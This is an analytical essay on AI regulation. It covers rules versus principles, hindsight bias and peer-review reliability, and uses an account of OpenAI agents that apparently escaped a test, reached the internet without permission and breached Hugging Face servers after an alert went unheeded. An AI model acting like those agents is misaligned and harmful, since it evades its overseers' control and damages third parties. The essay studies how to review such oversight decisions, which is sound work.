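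The staff concluded that bright lines did more harm than good in accounting. One of their examples concerned mergers. Suppose a company pays $1,000 in shares for another whose assets are recorded at $400, and the acquired business earns $300 in its first year. One accounting method let the buyer report the full $300, while another made it deduct the extra $600 over six years, or $100 a year, so it reported $200. A buyer could use the first method only if it acquired at least 90% of the other company's shares. Companies therefore spent money arranging mergers to meet that threshold, even though the business they bought was the same.

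The staff preferred standards that state a clear objective and give enough guidance to apply it, with few exceptions and no percentage tests. They rejected broad principles without guidance because they thought similar companies would reach different answers. This was a policy argument, and they acknowledged that nobody could test the change directly before making it.

### What precise standards did in accounting

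Researchers have since tested part of the argument by studying leases. A company that leases an aircraft for most of its useful life is in much the same position as one that borrows money to buy it. Recording the lease on its balance sheet increases the debt it reports. The American standard of the time required this if the lease met any one of several tests, including covering at least 75% of the asset's life. The international standard referred to "the major part" of that life.

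In *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011), financial executives decided how to report a hypothetical lease that could reasonably be treated in two ways. Those given the vaguer of two standards were much more likely to choose the less flattering treatment, and they agreed with one another more. *Financial Reporting Outcomes under Rules-Based and Principles-Based Accounting Standards* (Collins, Pasewark and Riley, 2012) reports a similar pattern in the accounts of large companies.

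| Measure | Precise standard | Less precise standard |
|---|---|---|
| Executives who put the lease on the balance sheet | 19 of 49 | 40 of 47 |
| Median share of leases on companies' balance sheets, 2009 | 3% | 10% |
| Companies with no leases on the balance sheet | 10 of 32 | 4 of 32 |

The likely explanation is that a company can stay safely below a known line by signing a lease for 74% of an asset's life, but has no such protection under a vague standard. In *How Principles-Based Accounting Standards Impact Litigation*, Lim and Cheng (2016) attribute the executives' greater caution to worries about second-guessing and the costs that regulators and lawsuits might impose. In an experiment with 97 auditors, Cohen and colleagues also found that auditors were more likely to restrain aggressive reporting under the less precise standard.

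These results count against the claim that bright lines restrain a self-interested company better than principles do. But the effect may not be general. *The standard-setters' toolkit*, a study of retail and transport companies in Australia, Canada, the UK and the US, found that removing bright-line tests did not materially increase the number of leases on balance sheets. The two sets of standards in the comparison of large companies also differed in more than the 75% line.

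Evidence beyond leases is mixed too. Lim and Cheng cite research by Folsom and colleagues, who found that companies relying more on principles-based American standards reported earnings that better predicted their future cash flows. But Ahmed and colleagues found more signs of manipulation among companies in 20 countries that adopted the international standards in 2005 than among companies elsewhere.

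The effect of a vague standard on AI developers depends largely on whether they expect anyone to question their judgments. An executive who fears a lawsuit may apply such a standard cautiously, while a developer who expects no audit may choose whatever reading it likes. Agoglia and colleagues found that a strong audit committee, the part of a board that oversees the accounts, made executives less aggressive under the precise standard but had no effect under the vaguer one. Oversight may still be necessary under principles, because the executives in the experiment already worked in a country where regulators and shareholders often sue.

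Research on lawsuits also supports the claim that breaches of rules are easier to prove. Kathryn Kadous and Molly Mercer asked mock juries to decide cases against auditors who had allowed aggressive accounting. Most juries found against the auditor when the accounting violated a precise standard, but most found for the auditor when the standard was imprecise, even though the accounting was the same.

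Plaintiffs seem to prefer suing over breaches of principles rather than detailed rules. Dain Donelson, John McInnis and Richard Mergenthaler examined American securities class actions over alleged accounting violations from 1996 to 2005 and found that plaintiffs were more likely to cite areas governed by principles-based standards than by rules-based ones. Lim and Cheng suggest that a company accused of breaking a complicated rule can more easily claim it made an innocent mistake. Plaintiffs may also have cited the principles-based areas because they include some of the most important figures in the accounts, such as revenue.

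Together, the two studies suggest that regulators enforcing principles may find it easy to make an accusation but hard to win the case. The evidence is indirect, because the mock juries judged auditors rather than the companies, and class actions often settle before reaching a jury.

### Fair notice in UK financial regulation

A company that breaks a principle can object that nobody told it what the principle required. The UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated banks until 2013, had to answer this objection because it could punish a firm for breaching any of its 11 broad Principles for Businesses, even if the firm had broken no detailed rule. These principles included treating customers fairly and taking reasonable care in managing risk.

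In its Enforcement Guide, the FSA promised not to judge past conduct by later, higher standards. It said it would take action only if the firm could have worked out at the time that its conduct fell short. But it did not accept this as a formal legal test, and it warned that even conduct widespread in the industry could breach a principle.

Banks sold payment protection insurance, which was meant to cover a borrower's repayments after an illness or job loss, to many people who did not need it or could not claim on it. In 2010, the FSA told firms to consider the Principles, as well as the detailed sales rules, when they handled complaints about past sales. The British Bankers' Association challenged this in court, arguing that it added obligations the rules had not contained. The High Court rejected the challenge in 2011, holding that the Principles could require more than the detailed rules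 did.

The banks had fair notice in one sense, since the Principles were already in force when they made most of the disputed sales. But a firm that had relied on the detailed rules could still be surprised to be found in breach of the Principles. ARI would leave AI developers in a similar position, because complying with its federal standards would not protect them from liability under state law. Developers would know the minimum federal requirements, but not whether a court would consider meeting them enough.

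An AI regulator could make the FSA's promise more useful by publishing dated examples of what it considers acceptable. Without them, a reviewer in 2028 who wants to know what "state-of-the-art" testing meant in September 2026 would have to reconstruct it from papers and company reports. The reviewer might then include methods that few developers knew about at the time.

*Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation* (2008), by the legal scholar Julia Black, describes why principles-based regulation is hard to keep in balance. Principles give firms flexibility, but firms that fear punishment may all copy the same cautious practice. No one will take principles seriously unless regulators enforce them, but firms will demand detailed rules if enforcement is too harsh. The approach can also build trust between firms and regulators, but it needs that trust to work.

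Her first two paradoxes fit the accounting evidence, in which fear of second-guessing led to both caution and demands for guidance. The third is a particular problem for frontier AI. After the Hugging Face breach, state attorneys general have little reason to trust OpenAI's judgment, and OpenAI has an incentive to write down as little as possible.

### What went wrong at Northern Rock

Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, relied heavily on borrowing from financial markets instead of customers' deposits. When those markets froze in the summer of 2007, it could no longer raise enough money, and in September its customers queued to withdraw their savings. Critics of principles-based regulation often cite Northern Rock as a failure of the whole approach.

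The FSA's internal audit, published in March 2008, put more of the blame on how FSA staff had supervised the bank. Supervisors had not pressed the bank's managers hard enough about the weakness of its business model as markets changed. Senior officials had not adequately checked the supervisors' work, and the FSA had assigned too few people to the bank and had not made full use of the information it held. After assessing the bank in early 2006, the FSA scheduled its next full assessment for three years later and did not require the bank to follow a program for reducing its risks.

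The Northern Rock audit is weak evidence that fixed rules would have done better. The bank was already subject to numerical capital requirements, and in the summer of 2007 it announced that it had capital to spare and raised its dividend. Those requirements covered its ability to absorb losses on loans, but the danger was in how it funded them. A rule limiting its dependence on market borrowing might have helped, but someone would have had to identify that danger first.

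The case is better evidence about supervision. A principle requiring adequate risk management does little if nobody asks the managers difficult questions. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, said in 2009 that a principles-based approach does not work with people who have no principles, and the FSA moved toward more intrusive supervision. ARI wants a dedicated team to examine each AI developer continuously, as Federal Reserve supervisors do with the largest banks. In its scenario, examiners who work inside the company notice when a test that used to take six weeks takes two.

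### Which AI judgments could become rules now

A decision is ready to become a rule if a reviewer can check compliance without making the original judgment again, and if a company doing only the minimum to comply would still reduce the risk. Many decisions about how to test a model and respond to warnings meet both conditions, but decisions about how much risk to accept do not.

| Decision | Possible rule | Ready now? | What could change the answer |
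|---|---|---|---|
| Which version to test | Test a version that does not refuse, and report both sets of scores | Yes | Evidence that removing refusals badly damages the model's abilities |
| How to report expert opinion | Ask for numerical probabilities before a release | Yes | Evidence that experts' numbers are less informative than their reasons |
| When to pause a test | Pause if staff cannot rule out a top-priority alert within 30 minutes | Yes | Records of staff downgrading alerts to avoid a pause |
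| How hard to test | Use a minimum set of tools and number of attempts | Yes, with frequent updates | Outsiders repeatedly getting much higher scores |
| Whether a model has crossed a capability threshold | Set a fixed pass mark | For a few tests at most | Trials showing that the score predicts what people can do with the model |
| Whether safeguards are adequate | Require a minimum refusal rate | No | Evidence that the rate predicts whether determined attackers succeed |
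| Whether to accept the remaining risk | Set a maximum probability of catastrophe | No | Reliable estimates, and a political decision about the limit |

A minimum refusal rate is an example of a rule that would be dangerous to set too early. If the law required Astra to refuse 95% of dangerous biological requests, up from the 82.9% that SecureBio measured, OpenAI could comply by making the model refuse almost every question about viruses, including those from doctors. An attacker who knew how to disguise a request might still get an answer. The reviewer could easily check the refusal rate, but it would not measure how well the safeguards worked against attackers.

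A fixed limit on a model's score for a dangerous ability has the opposite weakness, because a developer can stay below it by testing less thoroughly. In the earlier example of the 100 hacking tasks, the model scored above or below 60 depending on the number of attempts, so a limit of 60 would mean little unless the rule also fixed the number of attempts and the tools. Regulators should therefore standardize the testing method before they set the limit.

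Legislators could also test a proposed rule against past decisions before adopting it. A rule requiring misalignment safeguards for every model rated High in cybersecurity would have settled the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex in advance. If the model lacked long-range autonomy, the rule would also have required OpenAI to add safeguards it did not need. Legislators could decide that this was acceptable because the company's tests for autonomy were so weak.

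The 30-minute rule's effect on the events of June 27 is less certain. The suspicious scanning was real, so staff could not have dismissed the alert as a false alarm, and they would have had to pause the test if the alert had top priority. OpenAI's public account does not establish whether it did. A regulator adopting the rule would also need to define which alerts receive top priority. Otherwise, the on-call engineer would have to judge how to label the alert instead of whether to stop the test.

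## Can reviewers set aside what happened afterwards?

Anyone now reviewing OpenAI's June 27 decision to let a hacking test continue knows that the company's agents broke into Hugging Face about two weeks later. Hindsight bias may make the breach seem more predictable than it was, and outcome bias may make the decision seem worse just because the breach followed. A process review is therefore fair only if reviewers can set the breach aside. But ignoring every outcome would be a mistake, because an outcome is sometimes evidence of how carefully people acted.

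### What one outcome proves

The earlier example had as many careless releases as careful ones. Suppose instead, again with invented numbers, that 20% of release decisions are careless, and that serious harm follows 10% of careless decisions and 2% of careful ones. Out of 1,000 decisions, the 200 careless ones lead to 20 incidents and the 800 careful ones to 16. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, a reviewer who knows only that harm occurred should put the chance of carelessness at 56% (20 out of 36). If no harm occurred, the chance is 19% (180 out of 964), barely below the initial 20%. A reviewer therefore has good reason to open an investigation when harm occurs, but little reason to skip one just because it didn't.

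In *Judgment by outcomes*, Hershey and Baron (1992) asked when it is justified to judge decisions by their results, and objected that earlier research had not established that doing so was a bias. They had already explained why outcomes can matter in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), which distinguished what only the decision-maker knew from what the reviewer also knows. If a reviewer doesn't know the odds a surgeon faced, a patient's death suggests that the odds were poor. Outcomes are most useful when the reviewer has little other information, especially if the decision-maker has a reason to mislead.

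Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that Hershey and Baron's criticism rested on a probabilistic version of a familiar fallacy: carelessness leads to harm, harm occurred, therefore someone was careless. This objection is fair against a reviewer who treats harm as proof of carelessness, but it does not defeat the calculation above, which allows for how common carelessness is and how often careful people cause harm. If only 1% of decisions were careless, harm would raise the probability of carelessness to just 5%.

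A reviewer with nearly complete records is in a similar position. In an example from *The skewing effect of outcome evidence*, a road accident may suggest that the driver was speeding. If the car recorded its speed, the accident adds nothing on that point. Suppose a developer's files show which tests staff ran, what they found and why they went ahead, leaving only a 1% chance that the reviewer has missed something careless. Learning that harm occurred should then raise the reviewer's estimate of that chance from 1% to 5%, instead of from 20% to 56%. As with the bank's loan estimates, anything new that reviewers learn from the incident about the risk matters for the developer's next decision.

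Courts face the same problem. Parents who challenge a school's plan for a disabled child must show that the plan was unreasonable when the school adopted it. *Hindsight Evidence*, a law review article, notes that they often bring test results showing that the child later made no progress. According to *The skewing effect of outcome evidence*, behavioral economists believe that judges and juries who see such evidence irrationally overestimate fault, while rational choice theorists reply that they are sensibly updating their beliefs. Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, sees good reason to think that the bias is real, but argues that commentators have not adequately separated it from the rational use of outcomes. An experiment can separate the two by giving participants everything the decision-maker knew, so that the outcome adds no information about whether the decision was reasonable.

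### Identical decisions with different endings

Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975). He described events to people and told some of them how the events had ended. Those who knew the ending judged it more likely than the others did, and differed on which facts in the description were relevant. They were largely unaware of this effect and overestimated what others had been able to foresee. A reviewer could therefore sincerely but wrongly claim to have ignored an outcome.

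Baron and Hershey looked for a separate effect of outcomes on ratings of the decision itself, so they told participants the odds. Their first experiment used 20 students and 15 medical cases. In one case, chest pain stopped a 55-year-old man from working. Bypass surgery would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. Students rated the decision to operate from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), once with a successful operation and once with a fatal one.

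*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated this case with 692 adults. Each saw only one version, so they couldn't repeat an earlier answer from memory, as many of the students said they had done. The table shows the average ratings.

| Who chose the operation | Study | Operation succeeded | Operation failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Baron and Hershey | 0.85 | −0.05 |
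| Physician | Aiyer and colleagues | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient | Baron and Hershey | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Patient | Aiyer and colleagues | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The two groups of participants had different views on whether the outcome should count. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students, and seven said no, although their ratings still showed the bias. In the replication, the average answer was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant that the outcome should definitely count. Participants who thought it should not count still gave better ratings after a success. A regulator would therefore have to persuade some reviewers that the outcome should not count and help the rest to set it aside.

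Participants might have suspected that a physician knew something the description left out. Baron and Hershey ruled this out in another experiment with gambles on a fair roulette wheel. In one gamble, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200 instead, they rated his decision 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Similarly, a developer that delays a risky model may look foolish if a competitor releases a similar one and no harm results.

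### Doctors, jurors and judges

Professional training does not remove the effect. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases of patients injured under anesthesia and wrote a second version of each that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists to rate the care. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of ratings that called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28 points. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs. The anesthesiologists relied on their own sense of reasonable practice rather than written criteria, as a reviewer might have to when judging whether safeguards were "sufficient".

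A more recent experiment shows that the bias can bring a rating down almost to a fail. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 Dutch supervisors of trainee family doctors scored the trainees' diagnostic decisions from 1 to 10, where 5 or less meant insufficient. The same decisions averaged 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly.

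Hindsight bias may be strongest for outcomes that few people expected. In 1981, Hal Arkes and colleagues gave physicians a case history and told some of them the supposed diagnosis. Being told a diagnosis made physicians two to three times as likely to favor it, but only for the two diagnoses that physicians who weren't told had considered least likely. If reviewers of AI incidents behave the same way, they will be least fair to developers after the most surprising accidents.

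Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, studied a decision much like a developer's choice about safeguards. A city had built a drawbridge that could trap ice and debris in winter and cause a flood. An operator who could raise the bridge would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth hiring if the annual chance of a preventable flood exceeded 10%. Seventy-six Stanford students heard nearly identical testimony from a weather expert, engineers and dock inspectors. Some acted as a planning committee before any flood, while the others acted as jurors after the city had decided against an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery.

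Only 6 of the 25 committee members (24%) would have hired the operator, but 29 of the 51 jurors (57%) held the city liable for not doing so. The judge had told the jurors to estimate the risk from the information available when the city decided.

Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledged that their jurors were students who decided alone, without the usual instruction that the plaintiff has to prove the case. Asking jurors for a probability also did not protect against the bias. Those who held the city liable put the annual risk at 18% on average, and those who cleared it put the risk at 7%. Some may have chosen a verdict first and then a number above or below 10% to match.

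Judges may be less prone to hindsight bias than jurors, as W. Kip Viscusi found in a 1998 study of American judges. Duh and Lin (2010), in *Outcome Knowledge, Experience, and Judges' Evaluation of Audit Quality*, tested judges in Taiwan, where investors usually sue an auditor only after the client has failed. Judges who knew the outcome rated the audit significantly lower, but the effect was weaker among those with more experience. These findings are encouraging for a specialist AI regulator, but its reviewers may see few serious incidents, while a judge may hear many cases about failed audits.

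Specialists in accident investigation also show the effect, though it is smaller. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) gave 212 people the findings of three hospital investigations and varied what happened to the patient. Participants held staff somewhat more responsible after a death than after little or no harm (3.25 against 2.99 on a five-point scale). Of the 41 experts, 10 recommended some form of punishment after a death and 6 after little or no harm. The outcome barely changed ratings of how avoidable the incident was, so knowing what happened does not affect every judgment in a review equally.

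Reviewers can also be too lenient. Peecher and Piercey (2008), in *Judging audit quality in light of adverse outcomes*, compared people's judgments of auditors with the probability of negligence implied by Bayes' theorem. According to *Judging Auditor Negligence*, a later paper, people were too harsh when that probability was below 40%, but gave the bad outcome too little weight when it was higher. In the example at the start of this section, carelessness was 56% likely once harm had occurred. A reviewer who knew nothing else might therefore blame the developer too little, and an instruction to disregard outcomes could make that error worse.

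### Warnings and written alternatives

The easiest remedy is to warn reviewers about hindsight bias. Kamin and Rachlinski tried this with 25 of their 51 jurors. The judge reminded them that "hindsight vision is always 20/20" and asked them to think of all the ways events might have turned out differently. Fourteen of the 25 (56%) still held the city liable, compared with 15 of the 26 jurors who weren't warned (58%). This gives no sign that the warning helped, but with such small groups, the experiment could have missed a real reduction of 20 points.

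An Idaho court nevertheless rejected expert testimony on hindsight bias in a negligence case against a hospital, reasoning that the average juror already knows that "hindsight is 20/20". Stetson University's *I'm not a doctor but I'm here to help* (2025) describes the court as equating knowledge of the phrase with an understanding of the bias. Hearing almost the same phrase from the judge had no measurable effect on the drawbridge jurors.

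According to Kamin and Rachlinski's review, earlier researchers had also tried urging people to try harder, paying them for unbiased answers and alerting them to the bias, all without success. More specific instructions may work better. In an experiment on judgments of auditors, a simple warning helped only slightly, but the outcome influenced judgments significantly less when the instructions explained why using it was an error in reasoning or stressed how serious the evaluation was.

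People can also adjust a probability when asked to estimate it as if the event had not yet happened. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who knew the outcome initially gave it an average probability of 59%. When the researchers then told them to answer as if they did not know the outcome, the average fell to 49%, which removed the usual bias. This is some evidence that people can set an outcome aside, but the participants were estimating how likely an event had been, which may be easier than deciding whether someone deserves blame for it.

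Writing down how events could have gone differently has better support as a way to reduce hindsight bias than only imagining it. Kamin and Rachlinski note that in the studies where this method worked, participants had to state reasons why other outcomes might have occurred, or list facts that supported them. Jurors in their own study only had to think about the alternatives. They suggested a verdict form that would make jurors write the alternatives down, but did not test it. Even in the successful studies, the method reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

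Baron and Hershey's research offers a partial explanation for outcome bias. When a physician's decision turned out badly, their participants gave more weight to the arguments against it, such as the risk of death. Reviewers could offset some of this by writing out the reasons to expect a harmless outcome. For the June 27 decision, a form might require them to list evidence from that day that the agents were still contained before listing any evidence that they were not. But Baron and Hershey did not find the same change in weighting when patients made the decision, so it cannot be the whole cause of the bias.

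### Hiding the outcome

An outcome cannot influence reviewers who do not know it. A commentary on AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety website run by a US government health agency, recommends hiding the outcome from people who classify diagnostic mistakes. It notes that radiologists read the same chest X-ray differently if they know what happened to the patient. It also recommends that an independent panel assess the care with a structured method.

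Hiding the outcome from reviewers has the strongest evidence of any remedy, because the experiments compare people who saw different outcomes or none. But it also removes legitimate evidence. If a developer's records are thin, the harm itself may be one of the best clues that staff missed something. Reviewers could avoid this loss by recording a judgment before learning the outcome. They would then have to explain any change to that judgment by pointing to something the outcome revealed about what staff knew or could have known.

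Reviewers may also guess the outcome. If regulators send them only decisions that ended in disaster, reviewers will assume a disaster even when the file does not mention one. Regulators should therefore also send them similar decisions that ended well.

Somebody has to know the outcome to find the relevant records. One solution is for an investigating team to establish what staff knew and for a separate panel, which isn't told the outcome, to judge how they acted on it. Legal scholars David Wexler and Robert Schopp proposed splitting negligence trials for a similar reason. There is some evidence that juries find less liability when courts split trials, but those trials usually separate liability from damages, so the jurors still know that an accident happened. Kamin and Rachlinski knew of no court that had split a trial to hide the outcome.

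The investigators could still pass their own bias to the panel. Fischhoff's participants changed their minds about which facts were relevant once they knew the outcome, and an investigator who knows about a breach may fill the file with signs that it was coming. To limit this, the rules should require investigators to select records by date and source instead of relevance. For example, the file could contain every alert and message that the on-call staff received during the shift, including those unrelated to the incident.

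Regulators should also review decisions that ended well. Baron and Hershey observed that governments rarely set up commissions of inquiry into policies that succeed. Lea and colleagues' participants showed the same tendency, rating the importance of an investigation at 4.73 out of 5 after a death and 4.09 after little or no harm. In the example of 1,000 decisions, a regulator who investigated only the 36 harmful ones would examine just 20 of the 200 careless decisions. A random sample of 100 harmless decisions would include about 19 more careless ones.

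*Cognitive biases in shoulder surgery decision-making*, a review for surgeons, recommends asking after a success whether the team was right for the right reasons. It cites evidence that reflecting on the reasoning behind decisions can reduce surgical errors, but that evidence does not show that the practice makes reviewers less biased. The case for sampling good outcomes rests mainly on the arithmetic, which holds even if reviewers remain just as biased, as long as they can recognize a careless decision when nothing went wrong.

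### A blinded review of the June 27 decision

These methods could be combined to review OpenAI's decision to let the test continue. The table shows one possible order.

| Stage | What the reviewers see | What they write down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The alert, what responders traced it to, and other records available to the on-call staff that day | Whether they would stop the test, how likely it is that the agents have escaped control, and why |
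| 2 | The staff's decision and any reasons they recorded | Whether the decision was reasonable |
| 3 | What another OpenAI team had observed in May | Whether this changes either answer |
| 4 | The breach of Hugging Face | Any further change, and the fact about June 27 that justifies it |

Reviewers answer the question themselves first, to avoid anchoring on the staff's decision. They don't see the May observations until the third stage, which separates two possible failures. If most reviewers would continue the test at first but stop it once they learn that agents had already reached the internet without permission, the main fault was probably that nobody gave the on-call staff this information.

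The file should also show how often similar alerts had been harmless. Axios listed the June 27 alert among several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, but it made that list after the breach. If 49 of the previous 50 such alerts had been harmless, staff had some reason to expect another false alarm, but they had much less excuse if 20 of the 50 had been serious. OpenAI's public account does not include the number of earlier false alarms.

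At the last stage, learning of the breach should change few reviewers' judgments. The attack came from later runs, so the breach was probably only a little more likely after a careless decision on June 27 than after a careful one. Suppose the chance of a breach was 10% after a careless decision and 8% after a careful one. A reviewer who had thought there was a 20% chance that the decision was careless should then raise that only to about 24%.

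It is too late to run this review properly, because nearly everyone qualified to take part knows what happened. Fortune reported that METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis on the same day that OpenAI published its 37-page technical report. Axios reported that the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and could read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems. Changing the names would not disguise the case, because few other incidents involve AI agents that turned a software service into a message board. Removing that detail would hide the outcome, but it would also remove the main reason to take the alert seriously.

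A regulator could look for network-security specialists who had not followed the story, and ask them afterwards whether they recognized it. But these specialists might know too little about AI agents to judge the alert. For a famous case, the best substitute is probably a panel that knows the outcome, writes out the alternatives and judges the decision alongside similar ones that ended well. Nobody has shown that this combination would remove the bias.

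Such decisions would be easier to review before anyone knows how they will turn out. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach more than three weeks after the June 27 alert. If an independent panel had examined a sample of the company's alerts every week, it could have judged this one by early July, before the outcome was known. It might also have raised the May observations before OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on July 7. A weekly sample could still miss an important alert, so the panel would need to see every top-priority alert.

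### An experiment with AI reviewers

None of these experiments involved people reviewing an AI developer. To find out whether the results apply to such reviewers, a regulator could test the people who would do the work, such as its own staff, auditors and independent model testers. They would read the records of real decisions that developers had never made public. The regulator would randomly assign each reviewer to be told nothing about the outcome, told that it was harmless or told that it was harmful, and would keep the records otherwise identical.

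The main measure should be whether reviewers would find a breach, since a small change in a rating matters only if it changes the finding. If the effect were as large as in the drawbridge experiment, about 34 reviewers in each group would give the regulator an 80% chance of detecting it. A smaller effect would require more reviewers, or more cases for each reviewer. The files should range from careful decisions to plainly careless ones, because Peecher and Piercey's results suggest that reviewers may judge the careful ones too harshly and the careless ones too leniently. Another group could be told of the harm but fill in the form listing alternatives.

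If reviewers who knew of the harm reached the same findings as those who didn't, regulators could stop hiding outcomes from reviewers and use them as evidence where records are incomplete. If the findings matched only when reviewers used the written form, regulators should require it in famous cases. If the findings differed whatever the method, regulators should base penalties on judgments that a panel recorded before the outcome was known, and use later reviews of famous accidents mainly to prevent further accidents.

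## Do expert reviewers agree with one another?

Hiding the outcome makes a review fairer, since anesthesiologists in Caplan and colleagues' study changed their ratings when the injury changed. But reviewers can still disagree about an identical file. If two equally qualified reviewers would disagree about whether a developer judged well, the finding depends partly on who received the file. Medicine has the longest record of measuring this kind of disagreement, because hospitals have asked doctors to review one another's cases for decades.

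### How medical peer review works

*Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* (Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues, 2018) describes how a Dutch university hospital reviews patient deaths. Experienced nurses screen the records of all patients who died there for "triggers", or clues that medical care may have caused harm. If a record has at least one trigger, a specialist in the relevant field examines it, such as a surgeon for a death during surgery. The specialist then presents the case to at least four members of a nine-member committee. After consulting the doctors involved, the committee decides whether an adverse event (unintended harm from care) occurred, whether it was potentially preventable and whether it contributed to the death.

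Reviewers can use explicit or implicit criteria. Explicit criteria are written in advance, such as whether a patient with chest pain had a heart tracing within ten minutes. With implicit criteria, reviewers rely on their own professional sense of adequate care. The difference is much like that between rules and principles. Many hospitals combine the two in a structured implicit review, where all reviewers use a form to assess the same parts of the record but reach their own verdict.

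England uses a version called structured judgement review. According to *Understanding the factors influencing implementation of a new national patient safety policy*, senior clinicians generally screen all deaths and send any that worry them to a colleague who usually had no direct part in the patient's care. *Consequences of the emergency response to COVID-19* describes a review of deaths in one British city early in the pandemic, in which panel members scored each case independently and then met to agree on a score.

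### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Klein and colleagues had the Dutch committee review 50 of its old records again without seeing its earlier verdicts.

| | Second review: no adverse event | Second review: adverse event |
|---|---|---|
| **First review: no adverse event** | 19 | 6 |
| **First review: adverse event** | 3 | 22 |

The verdicts matched in 41 of the 50 cases, or 82%, but some would have matched by chance. The committee found an adverse event in 50% of the records the first time and 56% the second, so two unrelated sets of verdicts with those rates would match in 0.50 × 0.56 + 0.50 × 0.44, or 50%, of cases. Kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance reviewers achieve. Here it is (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.64. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

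The committee was less consistent about whether an adverse event was preventable. Its verdicts still matched 65% of the time, but kappa fell to 0.32. When a different specialist reviewed the case the second time, kappa was 0.03, although this figure comes from so few cases that the true value could be above 0.5. Klein and colleagues suspect that the committee lacked a clear definition of "preventable". A reviewer asked whether a developer's safeguards were "sufficient" would have the same difficulty.

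### How often doctors disagree

The Dutch result on preventability is typical. Ronald Goldman reviewed the research in the early 1990s and found an average kappa of 0.31, using a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near agreement. *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation* cites this figure and a later review by Richard Lilford and colleagues, in which kappa ranged from 0.32 to 0.70.

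*Identifying adverse events caused by medical care* (1996) examined 7,533 pairs of reviews of New York hospital records by 127 physicians. In 12.9% of the pairs, the two reviewers disagreed sharply about whether an adverse event had occurred, compared with 10% in which both found one. They agreed most about wound infections and least about failures to diagnose or treat. The low agreement about failures to act is a bad sign for AI reviews, where the complaint will often be that a developer didn't run a test or respond to a warning.

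Much of the variation comes from how strict each reviewer is. Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, gave the same 319 cases to 30 physicians. The most lenient found adverse events in 7% of them and the strictest in 68%. The physicians unanimously ruled out an adverse event in seven cases but never unanimously found one. Neither experience nor attitudes to patient safety predicted how strict a physician would be. A regulator therefore probably could not identify strict reviewers from their résumés and would have to compare their verdicts on the same files.

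Forster and colleagues used the pattern of agreement to estimate that a typical reviewer caught 64% of true adverse events and wrongly flagged 17% of other cases. The table shows the results we would expect in the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, of which 200 were careless, if AI reviewers were equally accurate and made independent errors.

| Votes needed for a finding | Careless decisions found | Careful decisions wrongly condemned | Share of findings that are correct |
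|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 128 of 200 | 136 of 800 | 48% |
| Two of three | 141 of 200 | 61 of 800 | 70% |
| Three of three | 52 of 200 | 4 of 800 | 93% |

If a single reviewer decided each case, slightly more than half of the developers found careless would actually have judged carefully. A panel of three that had to be unanimous would nearly eliminate these false findings, but it would miss about three-quarters of the careless decisions. A regulator might therefore require a unanimous panel to impose a fine and a majority to order more testing.

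These estimates use the pattern of agreement among reviewers as a guide to the truth. If nearly all reviewers share a mistaken belief, the method will count their error as accuracy.

Clinicians also seem to agree less about how well patients were cared for than about how they fared. In *Peer review of the quality of care* (1997), geriatricians and specialist nurses reviewed the records of 313 frail older patients. Reliability, the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between cases, was above 0.40 for five measures of how patients fared but for no measure of how well staff had managed their care. This was partly because physicians and nurses applied different standards. AI reviews could have the same problem if a panel combines security engineers with biologists.

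### How noise creates failures

Disagreement can also make bad judgment look more common than it is. In 2001, Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer published a study of 111 deaths in American veterans' hospitals. Reviewers thought that optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths and rated 6% as probably or definitely preventable, according to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*. After accounting for how much reviewers varied and how long patients would otherwise have lived, Hayward and Hofer estimated that there were 5,000 to 15,000 preventable deaths a year nationally. The Institute of Medicine had estimated 44,000 to 98,000.

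In *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016) isolated the effect of reviewer variation by analyzing 383 American reviews of 111 deaths and British reviews of 191 deaths. In each country, reviewers judged the death probably or definitely preventable in about 9% of individual ratings. After the researchers adjusted for differences between reviewers and inconsistency from one review to the next, less than 1% of deaths remained in those categories.

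Suppose every death in a hospital had the same 10% chance of being preventable. Reviewers' estimates would scatter around 10%, and a few would land above 50%. A hospital that counted those few as preventable would report preventable deaths even though no case was worse than any other. Similarly, if a regulator gave each AI file to a single reviewer and counted the findings of breach, it could blame developers for carelessness when the reviewers were just strict.

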